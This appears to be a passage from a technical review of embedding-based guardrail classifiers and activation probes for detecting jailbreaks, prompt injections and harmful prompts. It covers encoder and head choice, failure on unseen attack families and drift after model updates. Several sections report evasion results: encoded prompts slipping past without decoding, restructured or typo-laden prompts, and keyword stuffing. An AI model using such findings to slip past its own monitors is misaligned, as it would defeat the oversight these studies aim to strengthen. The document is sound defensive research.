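Native speakers found a larger weakness when they wrote 391 new test cases, including harmless requests with alarming keywords and texts with substituted characters. LionGuard 2 correctly classified 85.5% of the Chinese cases and 79.5% of the Malay cases, but only 40.7% of the Tamil cases. Since 72 of the 108 Tamil cases were unsafe, a filter that flagged everything would have got 66.7% of them right.

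An unfamiliar language can also push a filter towards refusing too much. Rzepka and colleagues trained their filters for the Japanese export-control chatbot only on Japanese, then tested them on 34 unwanted questions translated into English. Filters built on a purely Japanese encoder refused all 34. The centroid filter refuses whatever lies far from the permitted questions, and text that the encoder can't represent properly may well lie far from them, so this result probably doesn't mean that the encoder represents English well. With BGE-M3, which supports over 100 languages, the centroid filter refused only 82%. A harm classifier, by contrast, usually passes whatever does not resemble known harm, so poor language coverage is more likely to let attacks through.

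### The best encoder depends on the head

In the first version of LionGuard, the encoder mattered far more than the classifier head. In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) combined several encoders with three heads (a linear one, XGBoost and a small neural network), using 138,000 Singaporean forum comments. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, on which random guessing scores roughly the share of harmful texts, here about 0.08.

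The three heads scored far higher with a general embedding model than with two encoders adapted to the dialect or to the kind of harm. With BGE Large, the general model, they scored between 0.79 and 0.82. With SingBERT, a language model adapted to Singlish and informal Malaysian English, they scored between 0.16 and 0.19. With HateBERT, a model retrained on offensive Reddit comments, they scored about 0.08, no better than chance.

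Foo and Khoo conclude that both the number of parameters and the type of pre-training matter. BERT Large has slightly more parameters than BGE Large (340 million against 326 million) but scored only 0.183 with the linear head. BGE Small, which was trained for embeddings but has 24 million parameters, scored only 0.171. Part of the gap between BERT Large and BGE Large may also come from how the team extracted a single vector from the BERT models, whose original training does not teach them to summarise a whole text in one embedding.

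Ayub and Majumdar found the opposite pattern for prompt injection in 2024. They compared three purpose-built embedding models on 467,057 prompts, mostly in a random 80/20 split of the same public datasets. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a random forest beat logistic regression by 0.127 in AUROC. Swapping the embedding model lowered the random forest's AUROC by at most 0.034, from 0.764 with OpenAI's model to 0.731 with GTE-large and 0.730 with MiniLM. The GTE and MiniLM scores were nearly identical even though GTE's vectors are more than twice as long.

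The researchers probably calculated these AUROC figures from yes-or-no verdicts at a single threshold instead of from scores, because the figures would then closely fit the paper's precision and recall. Each figure would be the average of the true-positive rate and the true-negative rate (the share of harmless prompts passed). If so, the random forest caught about 56% of malicious prompts with OpenAI's embeddings and about 50% with MiniLM's, while logistic regression on OpenAI's embeddings caught about 32%, all at a false-positive rate of roughly 4%.

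The two studies are compatible. Foo and Khoo compared an embedding model with models not trained to embed whole texts, and they tested them on a dialect that is rare in most encoders' training data. Ayub and Majumdar compared three established embedding models on widely shared prompt collections. When all the encoders are reasonably good, using a classifier head that can draw a curved boundary may improve results more than using a better encoder.

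Recent work suggests that the classifier head matters less once the encoder is trained for the task. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) fine-tunes an encoder to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, then compares a classifier trained on those embeddings with a method that only measures distances to stored prototypes. The trained classifier's accuracy was 0.30 percentage points higher on two benchmarks and 1.76 points higher on a third.

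The choice of head can even reverse the ranking of encoders. Rzepka and colleagues added one to five random export-control terms to the start of each of 336 unwanted questions to make them look on-topic. The table shows the share of questions that each filter still refused with five added terms.

| Encoder | Centroid | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-Multilingual-Gemma2 | 100% | 51% |
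| Japanese BERT | 58% | 64% |
| BGE-M3 | 29% | 70% |
| Japanese-English Sentence-BERT | 20% | 57% |
| Multilingual-E5-Large-Instruct | 9% | 68% |

The Gemma-based encoder ranked first with the centroid but last with the support vector machine, while E5 ranked last with the centroid and second with the support vector machine. The researchers argue that the centroid succeeded because stray keywords dilute a question and move it away from the tight cluster of permitted ones. That fits the Gemma-based encoder, but with three of the other four encoders, the keywords moved most questions into the permitted region.

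The 100% is also limited evidence that the filters work. The study measured only how many unwanted questions they refused, so a filter that refused every question would have scored 100% too. All 86 permitted questions went into training, which left none for testing whether the filters refused permitted questions by mistake.

### Encoders that tie on one test and differ on another

The 2024 jailbreak study by Galinkin and Sablotny at NVIDIA shows how little a single test set can reveal. They trained several types of classifier head on four encoders and kept the best head for each. On their own test set, the four selected classifiers had nearly equal F1 scores, between 0.824 and 0.833. NV-Embed, built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, scored lowest and was the only encoder that worked better with a neural network than with a random forest. But it was the best encoder in the nearest-neighbour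 comparisons with stored prompts.

The researchers then tested two of the random forests on public data. One used Snowflake's encoder and the other NVIDIA's smaller NVE5.

| Test set | Snowflake: false positives | Snowflake: jailbreaks missed | NVE5: false positives | NVE5: jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own test set | 0.9% | 21.9% | 0.9% | 23.8% |
| ToxicChat | 0.2% | 81.3% | 4.6% | 29.7% |
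| JailbreakHub | 0.4% | 4.4% | 14.3% | 0.3% |

The researchers' own data gave no reason to prefer either encoder. On ToxicChat, a public collection of real user prompts, the Snowflake version missed four in five jailbreaks. The NVE5 version missed fewer, both there and on the public JailbreakHub dataset, but it raised far more false alarms. It blocked one in seven harmless prompts on JailbreakHub.

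These figures show that a threshold's false-positive rate on one dataset can stay similar on other datasets with one encoder but not with another. They do not show which encoder separates jailbreaks better, because the NVE5 version flagged more prompts of every kind, and a higher threshold would have reduced both its false alarms and the number of jailbreaks it caught. NVE5 also accepts far fewer tokens than Snowflake's encoder, which may matter for long jailbreak prompts.

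*GuardNet* (2026) cites the Snowflake version's F1 of 0.96 on JailbreakHub as evidence for lightweight classifiers. But JailbreakHub and the largest part of the training data come from the same earlier study of jailbreaks shared online. The F1 of 0.28 on ToxicChat is probably a better guide to performance on prompts from a new source, although that test set contained few jailbreaks.

### Training data and fine-tuning

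Training data can matter about as much as the encoder. Tan and colleagues kept LionGuard 2's architecture fixed and got an average F1 of 80.3 when they trained it on Singaporean comments alone, 45.3 on public English datasets alone, and 81.5 on both. The 35-point gap between the first two is larger than the spread among the six encoders on the internal test set (24 points) but smaller than their spread on Singlish (43.5 points). A good encoder therefore does not make up for training data from the wrong setting. Some public English datasets lowered F1 by as much as 30%, and the team dropped them.

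Some classifiers do well without an embedding model. *GuardNet* cites Corll (2026), who trained a linear support vector machine on short character sequences to detect attacks. This classifier reached an F1 of 0.92, while Meta's fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2 reached 0.59 on the same test set. Corll argues that carefully arranged training data matter more than model size. But the two classifiers were trained on different data, so the result does not show that character sequences are a better representation than embeddings.

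Developers can also improve a weak encoder by fine-tuning it. In a pilot on about 31,000 Singlish sentences, Tan's team fine-tuned Snowflake's encoder together with the heads, which took three hours on a T4 graphics processor. The fine-tuned encoder scored 67.3 on RabakBench's Singlish texts, while the frozen version scored 44.6 in the six-encoder comparison. The two runs used different training data, so the gain is approximate, but it would close about half the gap to OpenAI's frozen encoder. Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned in the same pilot, scored 89.8, slightly higher than any frozen encoder.

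More local text alone did not have this effect. Foo and Khoo trained three encoders further on 500,000 unlabelled forum comments by having them predict hidden words. BGE Large fell from 0.819 to 0.794 with the linear head, and SingBERT hardly changed. HateBERT rose from 0.083 to 0.187, still far too low to be useful. Fine-tuning seems to work because the labels mark which differences matter.

Studies disagree on whether fine-tuned models generally beat frozen encoders. Galinkin and Sablotny's random forests easily beat three fine-tuned BERT-type detectors on their own test set, but other developers had trained those detectors on different data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) trained its own classifiers to recognise known jailbreaks, and a BERT model whose encoder and classifier were trained together clearly beat the others on every measure. Fine-tuning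 can therefore be the stronger option when suitable labelled data is available, but it takes more computing time and may not carry over to new attacks.

### Why general leaderboards are a poor guide

Developers often choose an encoder from a public leaderboard such as MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which ranks embedding models by performance on many general tasks. This can work. Foo and Khoo picked BGE Large for its high rank on Hugging Face's embedding leaderboard, and it beat every other encoder they tried by a wide margin.

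However, a high MTEB rank does not guarantee a good safety classifier. Rzepka's group describes E5 as state of the art on MTEB, yet the centroid filter built on it refused only 9% of the keyword-stuffed questions. The support vector machine on the same embeddings refused 68%, a difference that could not have been predicted from E5's rank.

Leaderboard scores can be a poor guide to safety classification, partly because they measure other things. An encoder can earn a high average by finding relevant documents and recognising similar sentences, without separating harmful requests from harmless ones. An average can also hide a failure in one language, such as Cohere v4's in Tamil. General benchmarks do not test how many attacks a classifier catches when it is allowed to flag at most 1% of harmless traffic.

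The evidence against leaderboards is still limited. None of these studies compared many encoders' leaderboard ranks with their results on safety tasks, so a moderate correlation may well exist. Leaderboards are probably useful for shortlisting models, and BGE Large's success suggests that they can at least rule out models unsuited to embedding whole texts.

A developer choosing from the shortlist has to train the intended head on each encoder and compare recall at the same false-positive rate, separately for each language and for data from more than one source. Tan and colleagues likewise advise others to repeat the comparison on their own data, because the rankings may not carry over. This takes little time when a head trains in a minute or two. The Singapore team planned to keep testing new embeddings, and GovTech Singapore's *LionGuard* now includes versions built on two of Google's encoders.

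## How these classifiers do on unfamiliar attack styles

Deployed safety classifiers face attacks in styles that were not in their training data. Most published scores are a poor guide to how well they detect these attacks, because researchers usually draw the training and test texts from the same datasets. Studies that correct for this have mostly tested activation probes on language models, so their figures may not apply to classifier heads on purpose-built embedding models.

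### Holding out whole datasets

Researchers usually pool several datasets, shuffle the texts and set some aside for testing. But each dataset has its own typical length, layout and vocabulary, and many contain only harmful or only harmless texts, so a classifier can get the right answer by recognising which dataset a text came from. For example, if every email in the pool is harmless and every role-play prompt is harmful, a classifier that passes all emails and blocks all role-play makes no mistakes on the test texts, but it would miss an attack hidden in an email.

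A stricter procedure is to train the head on all but one of the datasets, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each dataset has been left out once. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this for linear probes, using about 105,000 texts from 17 datasets. Six of the datasets contained only harmful texts, and five contained only harmless ones. The table gives AUROC.

| Language model | Shuffled texts | Whole datasets held out |
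|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four models look equally good on shuffled texts, but their scores differ by up to nine points when whole datasets are held out. Part of the drop may arise because the held-out AUROC pools scores from 17 separately trained heads. Their best thresholds varied widely, so a head can separate its own test texts well and still lower the pooled figure.

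Results on individual datasets vary far more than the averages do. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of one held-out set of prompt injections, while a probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none of them.

More elaborate heads do not solve the problem. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested five head designs on Llama's hidden states with 29 datasets. AUROC fell from 0.998 on shuffled texts to between 0.81 and 0.92 on held-out datasets.

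Even leaving out a whole dataset can be too lenient a test, because the head may still be trained on the same kind of jailbreak from another dataset. To find out how a classifier handles a new style, a developer has to remove the whole attack family from every training dataset. Neither test covers an attacker who studies the classifier and adapts to it.

### What the probes learn

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes learn the typical wording of harmful requests instead of harmfulness. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, with at most 500 texts from each. The probes classified over 98% of test texts from the same two datasets correctly, but caught between 0 and 43% of the texts in two harmful datasets they had not seen. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, also scored above 95% on most of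 the same-source tests, so a high score on those tests doesn't show that a classifier understands the texts.

The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure. The probes flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes flagged at most 17%. Sentence structure alone was often enough to trigger them. Vocabulary often triggered them too, as they flagged 40 to 80% of a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words.

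These experiments show what the heads learned, but the hidden states may contain more. With only two training sources, no harmless text had the form of a harmful request, so a head could separate the two classes by form alone. The same language models also classified 96.5 to 100% of prompts correctly when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was harmful.

It is also unclear how much of the drop on new datasets comes from shortcuts like these. Fomin split Llama's hidden states into more interpretable features and looked at the 50 that mattered most to the head. The usefulness of 14 depended on whether a particular dataset was in the training data, but removing all 14 changed AUROC by only 0.1 points because other features took their place. Seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its data sources changed the held-out results by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.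 The worst method deleted the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. This improved detection on one set of injections by 21 points and worsened it on another by 34, so the directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack.

A language model may work out that a prompt is harmful only when asked to. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested this by adding a short instruction after the user's prompt and using a probe to read the hidden state at the end of the instruction. The model processes the instruction on a temporary copy of its stored state, so its answer to the user does not change. Asking the model to classify the prompt as malicious or benign raised AUROC on held-out datasets by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen, whose probe was already near the maximum. Asking it to classify the prompt with the unexplained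 labels "A" and "B" worked about as well. Telling it only to read the message carefully made little difference. The gains are small next to the losses in the table above, and nobody has shown that the improved probe responds to harm itself.

### Three attack families against one embedding head

*Reflex-Guard*, from August 2026, is one of the few studies to test a head on a purpose-built embedding model against separate attack families. The encoder is BGE-small, an English model with 384-number vectors. The training data were 13,000 harmful prompts from an Anthropic collection and 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. The best head, a set of boosted decision trees, caught 95.9% of 2,568 harmful test prompts from three other sources at its default threshold of 0.25.

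The harmless test prompts again came from AlpacaEval, so the head could have done well on these unfamiliar sources by flagging whatever does not resemble AlpacaEval. Its results on the Bengali prompts suggest that it did. These made up 800 of the harmful test prompts, and the head missed only about 105 harmful prompts in total, so it must have flagged at least about 695 of the Bengali ones. An English encoder is unlikely to represent what a Bengali prompt asks for, but it can easily tell Bengali from English instructions.

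The study then tested three attack families. Suffix-based attacks leave the harmful request readable and add meaningless characters. Encoded attacks turn the request into a string that a reader has to decode. Restructured attacks place the request in a harmless-looking setting.

| Attack family | Prompts | Mean score | Caught at 0.25 | Caught at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix-based | 60 | 0.79 | 100% | 100% |
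| Encoded, with a decoding step | 100 | 0.63 | 100% | 100% |
| Encoded, without decoding | 100 | 0.09 | 7% | – |
| Restructured | 60 | 0.05 | 0% | 100% |

The 7% figure is direct evidence that an embedding model does not decode its input. The failure here occurs in the encoder, and the fix is to decode the text before embedding it.

The classifier missed all 60 restructured prompts at the default threshold, but a lower threshold could have caught them. Each scored at least 0.03, while the highest score of any harmless test prompt was reportedly 0.027. If so, the head ranked every one of these attacks above every harmless prompt, which is an AUROC of 1. The embedding therefore contained a usable signal, and the head detected it without any training on this family of attacks.

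The lower threshold may not work as well on new prompts. The researchers chose it by trying a series of values, apparently on the same 60 prompts that they then reported as caught. The head caught 75% of them at a threshold of 0.04, 58% at 0.05, and none at 0.07. Because detection drops so steeply, a new batch of restructured prompts that scored only slightly lower could fall below 0.03 and be missed. The margin for harmless prompts is just as thin, since the highest-scoring one was only 0.003 below the threshold.

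The reported figures also conflict. At 0.25 the head had a precision of 95.2%, which implies that about 124 of the 2,000 harmless prompts scored 0.25 or more, yet none reportedly scored above 0.027. If the precision is right, at least 6% of harmless prompts would be flagged at 0.03, rather than none. The paper also puts most restructured prompts between 0.019 and 0.023, which is below the threshold that supposedly caught them all. That range is probably a mistake, because the results at the other thresholds imply a mean of about 0.05, which matches the table.

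Even if the scores are right, the classifier head may have detected the unusual settings of the restructured prompts rather than harm, because the harmless prompts were plain instructions from the training source. A better test would add harmless requests in the same settings and exclude any prompts used to choose the threshold.

### Harmless texts that look suspicious

A classifier that has learned the surface features of attacks will also flag harmless texts that share them, such as the alarming questions in the study by Wang and colleagues. Format can have the same effect as topic. When Fomin trained a probe on data that included office emails, the probe flagged 0.8% of new emails from the same collection. When Fomin left the whole collection out of the training data, the probe flagged 17.4%. At the same threshold, it flagged only 0.4% of a held-out set of general questions and instructions.

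A classifier's false-positive rate depends on the kind of harmless text it is tested on as well as on its threshold. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) compared new prompts with stored examples using the hidden states of models that read both text and images. They set thresholds to flag at most 0.1% of the harmless texts in their validation data. The version built on Gemma 3 flagged 6% of harmless test texts from other sources, and the version built on Phi-3.5 flagged 0.5%.

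### From forum posts to chatbot logs

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, report that a self-harm classifier trained on social media posts performed much worse on chatbot text. The classifier fed BERT embeddings into a small neural network, though the paper does not specify whether BERT was frozen. The training data came from two sections of Reddit, one for people with suicidal thoughts and one for teenagers. On new posts from the same sections, the classifier had a precision of 98% and a recall of 96%. On 20,000 texts from a company's chatbot logs, precision was 30% and recall was 36%.

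The published rates imply that the logs contained 89 texts about self-harm. The classifier caught 32, missed 57 and wrongly flagged 74 others. The low precision mostly reflects how rare the subject is in the logs, although Zhang and Ren stress the false alarms. The false-positive rate fell from 1.77% on the forum posts to 0.37% on the logs. If both error rates had stayed at their forum levels, precision would have been even lower, at about 20%. Recall did worsen, to 36%, although with only 89 texts that figure is uncertain by about ten points either way.

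Machine-written language seems to explain part of the loss. When the researchers had a language model paraphrase the forum posts, recall fell from 96% to 70%, while the false-positive rate hardly changed. They argue that the paraphrases kept the meaning because over 98% had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the original. That is weak evidence, since a sentence and its negation can also score above 0.8. One of their published paraphrases leaves out about half of the original post.

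### Remedies and their evidence

Preprocessing has the largest measured effect. The decoding step in *Reflex-Guard* raised detection of encoded prompts from 7% to 100% and took less than 0.1 milliseconds, but it works only for encodings that the developer has anticipated. All the encoded test prompts were harmful, so the test did not measure how many harmless encoded texts the system would block. Such false positives are a concern because the step adds a label to whatever it decodes, and the label itself might raise the score.

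*Reflex-Guard* also proposes a threshold of 0.03 for prompts that mention research or education and 0.25 for the rest. Students and researchers would then face the stricter filter, and the study has no separate test of harmless prompts that mention these subjects. Farzam and colleagues avoid the low threshold by looking for unusual framing directly, though such a detector could also flag a novelist's harmless request.

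There is better evidence for resetting the threshold for each encoder and type of input. Azov and colleagues applied their detector to Gemma 4 with settings they had chosen without using that model. Changing only the threshold raised the F1 score on text from 0.62 to 0.79. On images, the score rose from 0.68 to 0.98.

Changing a classifier's threshold can't help when the scores of harmful and harmless messages have come to overlap. In experiments by David and colleagues, a few ordinary typing errors per message cut a probe's recall from 97.4% to 85.4% at a 1% false-positive rate, and no other threshold restored both original rates. Retraining on text with typing errors reduced the loss to 3.7 points. Adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the hidden state there reduced it to 0.6 points, because an error's effect fades within about ten tokens.

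Labelled examples from the new setting helped the self-harm classifier most. Zhang and Ren ran the old classifier on the chatbot logs, had people check what it flagged, and added some of the false alarms to the training data as a third class. On the logs, precision rose from 30% to 82% and recall from 36% to 93%. The rise in recall is surprising, since the added texts were all harmless. Perhaps the classifier could no longer treat chatbot language as a sign of safety and had to rely on the content. However, the added texts came from the same logs as the test, so the new figures may overstate how well the classifier would do on other data. On two public benchmarks, the retrained classifier still had low precision and recall. The researchers blame wrong labels and the rarity of self-harm in those benchmarks, but poor generalisation could also explain the results.

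The last remedy is to add a second filter that fails on different texts. Two classifier heads that share an encoder tend to miss the same attacks, so the second filter should process the text differently. Fomin tested a probe on held-out datasets and compared it with Meta's fine-tuned Llama Guard.

| | Llama Guard | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests caught | 97.4% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 28.9% | 59.5% |
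| Injections in outside material caught | 27.4% | 53.1% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 3.0% | 3.7% |

If either filter could block a text, the pair would catch at least as many texts as the better filter alone in each of the first three rows, and would flag at most 6.7% of harmless texts. The pair might catch more, but these totals don't show how many texts both filters missed.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, found a similar pattern in two fine-tuned guardrails for robots. For one attack method, the first guardrail let through 67% of the prompts and the second let through 35%. For another method, the first let through 15% and the second 65%. Neither guardrail is a classifier head on frozen embeddings, and the study did not test the two together.

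Changing the encoder can matter as much. Azov and colleagues turned 140 prompt injections from one source into images. Their detector missed all of them when it used Gemma 3 and none when it used Phi-3.5, although the two versions also used different layers and thresholds. Gemma's hidden states did contain information about these injections, since averaging them over all tokens, instead of using only the last one, let the detector catch 76%. On text, the same change made the detector useless because it flagged more than 80% of harmless prompts.

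## How a shift in the embeddings changes the classifier's scores

In every test so far, the classifier used the same encoder that its head was trained on. When the encoder's maker updates the model, the same text gets a different embedding, a change called *embedding drift*. The head's weights, the training averages and the threshold stay the same, so the scores change. The damage depends more on the kind of shift in the embeddings than on its size.

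### Four kinds of drift

Let z(x) be the old embedding of text x after normalisation and standardisation, and z′(x) the new one, standardised with the old averages and standard deviations. If both have the same number of features, any change fits the form

z′(x) = A z(x) + c + ε(x).

The matrix A and the vector c are the same for every text, and together they give the best linear prediction of the new embeddings from the old ones. The remainder ε(x) differs from text to text. Any such matrix combines a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and stretches along perpendicular axes. The four kinds of drift are therefore a common shift (c), a change of spread (the stretches), a rotation, and noise that is independent for each text (ε). A frozen linear head now gives the score

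s′(x) = (Aᵀw) · z(x) + w · c + b + w · ε(x).

The classifier's score on a text's new embedding equals the score that a linear head with weights Aᵀw and constant b + w · c would give on the old embedding, plus an error that depends on the text.

If the shift c is the only change to the embeddings, every score moves by the same amount, w · c, so the operating point changes but AUROC does not.

Suppose that harmless texts score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of harmless texts and 75% of harmful ones. If an update adds 1 to every score, the false-positive rate rises to 9.2% and detection to 95%. The classifier *fails closed*, meaning that it flags far more harmless texts than intended. If the update instead subtracts 1, the false-positive rate drops to 0.04% and detection to 37%. The classifier *fails open*,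 meaning that it misses far more harmful texts than intended. This is harder to notice because users rarely complain about harmful prompts that get through.

AUROC is 0.983 before the update and after either shift, so a developer who checked only AUROC would conclude that nothing had changed. The value is Φ(3/√2), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t.

Medical tests have the same problem. *REDE* (2026), a study of gene-based cancer tests, found that differences between patient groups or laboratory platforms could move both cancer and non-cancer samples across a fixed cut-off without lowering AUROC.

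The size of a common shift says little about its effect, because only the part along w counts:

w · c = ‖w‖ ‖c‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the shift and the weights. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this on a language model's hidden states, not on a purpose-built embedding model. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B briefly on either general instructions or safety data. The average harmless prompt moved by 28.9 standard deviations in the first case and by 51.2 in the second. The cosines with the probe's weights were −0.0013 and 0.0408. The safety fine-tune therefore moved the prompts less than twice as far, but its effect on the average score was more than 50 times as large. Even so, its shift was nearly perpendicular to the weights, at about 88°.

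### Stretching, rotation and noise

A uniform stretch multiplies each score's distance from b by the same factor, k. If b = 0 in the example above, then with k = 1.2, harmless scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 and harmful ones average 3.6. The texts stay in the same order, so AUROC does not change, but the false-positive rate rises to 2.6%. With k = 0.8, the false-positive rate falls to 0.2% and detection falls to 54%. Uneven stretches are worse, because they change the relative weight of the features and can reorder the texts.

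Normalisation cancels a change in the length of the embeddings, but not a stretch around the average embedding, which changes the angles between texts.

A rotation preserves all distances and angles between embeddings, so no information is lost and a retrained head could do as well as the old one. The frozen head, however, now gives the scores it would have given by using the direction Aᵀw on the old embeddings, and the two classes may hardly differ in that direction. Suppose that both classes form round clusters, with the harmless one centred on the origin, and the update rotates the embeddings by an angle φ in a plane that contains w. The average difference in score between the classes shrinks from 3 to 3 cos φ. At 60° the difference is 1.5, and detection falls to 20% and AUROC to 0.856. At 90° the head does no better than chance. If the centre of the texts is not at the origin, the rotation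 moves it too, which shifts all the scores by the same amount.

Some evidence suggests that real updates cause such a change of direction. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning a language model often lowered the AUROC of frozen activation probes, and that retraining the probes recovered most of the loss. The signal was still in the activations, but the frozen probes' weights no longer lined up with its direction. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, rarely did much harm.

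Independent noise moves each text's score by a different amount. If the noise in every feature has standard deviation τ, the resulting noise in the score has standard deviation τ‖w‖. Suppose τ‖w‖ is 1, the same as the original standard deviation of the scores within each class. The standard deviation within each class then rises to √2, so more harmless texts reach the threshold, more harmful ones miss it, and AUROC falls to 0.933.

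This noise is the part of the change in the embeddings that no common linear rule accounts for. It normally stays the same from one run to the next, because the encoder gives the same text the same embedding. Some of it may carry useful information for a new head, but the frozen head can't distinguish that information from error.

The table applies each change separately to the same example.

| Change | AUROC | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts caught |
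|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Common shift of +1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% |
| Common shift of −1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |
| Stretch by 1.2 | 0.983 | 2.6% | 86% |
| Stretch by 0.8 | 0.983 | 0.2% | 54% |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.856 | 1.0% | 20% |
| Noise as large as the original spread | 0.933 | 5.0% | 68% |

Resetting the threshold fully corrects for the common shifts and the uniform stretches. After the rotation or the noise, it can restore the old false-positive rate but not the detection rate that went with it. Shire and Kim cite a similar result from an experiment by Varshney with constructed scores. Resetting the threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a shift but less than half of what was lost when the signal weakened.

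Real updates can combine all four changes, and harmful and harmless texts can move by different amounts. If the scores of harmful texts rise less than those of harmless ones, the gap narrows and AUROC falls. The false-positive rate depends only on the scores of harmless texts. Shire and Kim tried to reproduce changes in that rate by shifting and stretching the old scores of harmless prompts to match the new average and spread. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of 63 comparisons, and a shift alone did so in 73.0%.

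### The simulation by Sahoo and colleagues

Sahoo and colleagues made the most dramatic claim about drift at a 2026 workshop. They report that, in a simulation, a tiny disturbance of the embeddings made a good toxicity classifier perform no better than chance.

The researchers took 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of news-site comments that people rated for toxicity, with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic ones. They used 7,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. The encoders were two Qwen language models, one with 0.6 billion parameters and only basic pre-training, the other with 4 billion parameters and instruction tuning. The researchers took each comment's embedding from its last token, normalised and standardised it, and trained logistic regression classifiers on the results. Before any drift in the embeddings, the classifiers had an AUROC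 of 0.85 to 0.90.

No encoder was updated in the study. The researchers altered the test embeddings by formula, scaled them back to length 1 and scored them with the frozen head. The size of the drift is σ, which here has nothing to do with the logistic function. They tried three kinds:

- Gaussian drift adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of every embedding.
- Directional drift adds the same vector of length σ to every embedding. Its direction is random but fixed.
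- Subspace drift mixes each embedding with a randomly rotated copy of itself. The angle of mixing is σ times 90°.

AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50 at σ = 0.02. The loss was reportedly under 5% when σ was below 0.01, so the classifier's performance seemed to drop sharply between those two values of σ. The three kinds of drift had similar effects, and at their largest sizes all of them brought AUROC to between about 0.46 and 0.52.

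In the detailed results, the collapse occurs at a slightly different point, with an AUROC of 0.4975 at σ = 0.028. That σ does not fit the evenly spaced drift sizes the paper describes, so the headline and detailed figures may come from different runs.

### How errors stay confident

After the drift, the classifier was reportedly right 51.7% of the time, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. It reportedly made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8.

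Confidence can stay high because it does not measure whether an answer is right. For logistic regression with a threshold of 0.5, the confidence in either verdict is

1 / (1 + e^(−|s|)),

so it depends only on how far the score s lies from zero. Take a harmless text with a score of −2. The classifier passes it with a confidence of 0.88. If drift adds 5, the score becomes 3, and the classifier now blocks the text with a confidence of 0.95. The verdict is wrong, but the score is further from zero than before. Large noise therefore tends to produce many confident verdicts, right and wrong alike.

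A shift common to all prompts can raise average confidence while making the classifier worse. Suppose a typical harmless prompt scores −3 and a harmful one scores 1, and an update subtracts 2.5 from both. The classifier's confidence that the harmless prompt is harmless rises from 0.95 to above 0.99. The harmful prompt now scores −1.5, so the classifier passes it with a confidence of 0.82. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, a dashboard that tracks average confidence would show an improvement.

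The exact share of errors made with confidence is uncertain because the published figures conflict. The paper puts it at 72%, but also reports that 38.4% of all test texts received confident wrong answers. With 48.3% of answers wrong, the share would be about 80%.

The average confidence of 0.73 also seems too low. A classifier at chance that is confidently wrong on 38.4% of texts should be confidently right on about as many, so roughly 77% of its verdicts should have confidence above 0.8. If all of these were barely above 0.8 and the rest were at the minimum of 0.5, the average would already be 0.73. The actual average should be well above that, especially since the paper describes the confidence of wrong answers as approaching 1.

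The researchers argue that standard monitoring would miss these failures. A monitor that only checks whether confidence looks acceptable would miss them, but the reported fall in confidence from 0.85 to 0.73 would be easy to detect on a fixed set of texts. With 2,000 texts, the standard error of the average confidence is below 0.006, so chance could not explain a drop of 0.12. The developer would then know that the scores had changed, but not how many verdicts were wrong.

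### One degree or thirty-one

Sahoo and colleagues describe σ = 0.02 as about 1° of drift. This would be alarming if it were true of all three kinds, since almost any update could plausibly turn embeddings by 1°. But in the Gaussian version, 0.02 is the noise in each feature, not the length of the whole disturbance. The paper gives the smaller model's embeddings 896 features, so the noise vector has a typical length of

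0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60.

In so many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the original embedding. The embedding has length 1 and the noise has length 0.60, so the noise turns the embedding by about arctan(0.60) = 31°. To turn it by only 1°, the noise per feature would have to be about 30 times smaller.

Noise of 0.02 is also large compared with the features. The squares of an embedding's 896 features add up to 1, so a typical feature is about 1/√896 = 0.033 in size. Its standard deviation across texts is typically no larger than that, and it is smaller if the embeddings share a large common part. Standardisation divides each feature by its standard deviation, so noise that looks small in the raw embedding becomes large.

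The other two kinds of drift are much smaller at the same σ. The last column of the table gives the effect expected from the formulas.

| Kind of drift | Angle at σ = 0.02 | Angle at σ = 0.15 | Expected effect on AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 31° | 77° | Clear decline |
| Directional | 1.1° | 8.5° | Almost none |
| Subspace | 1.8° | 13.5° | Probably small at σ = 0.02 |

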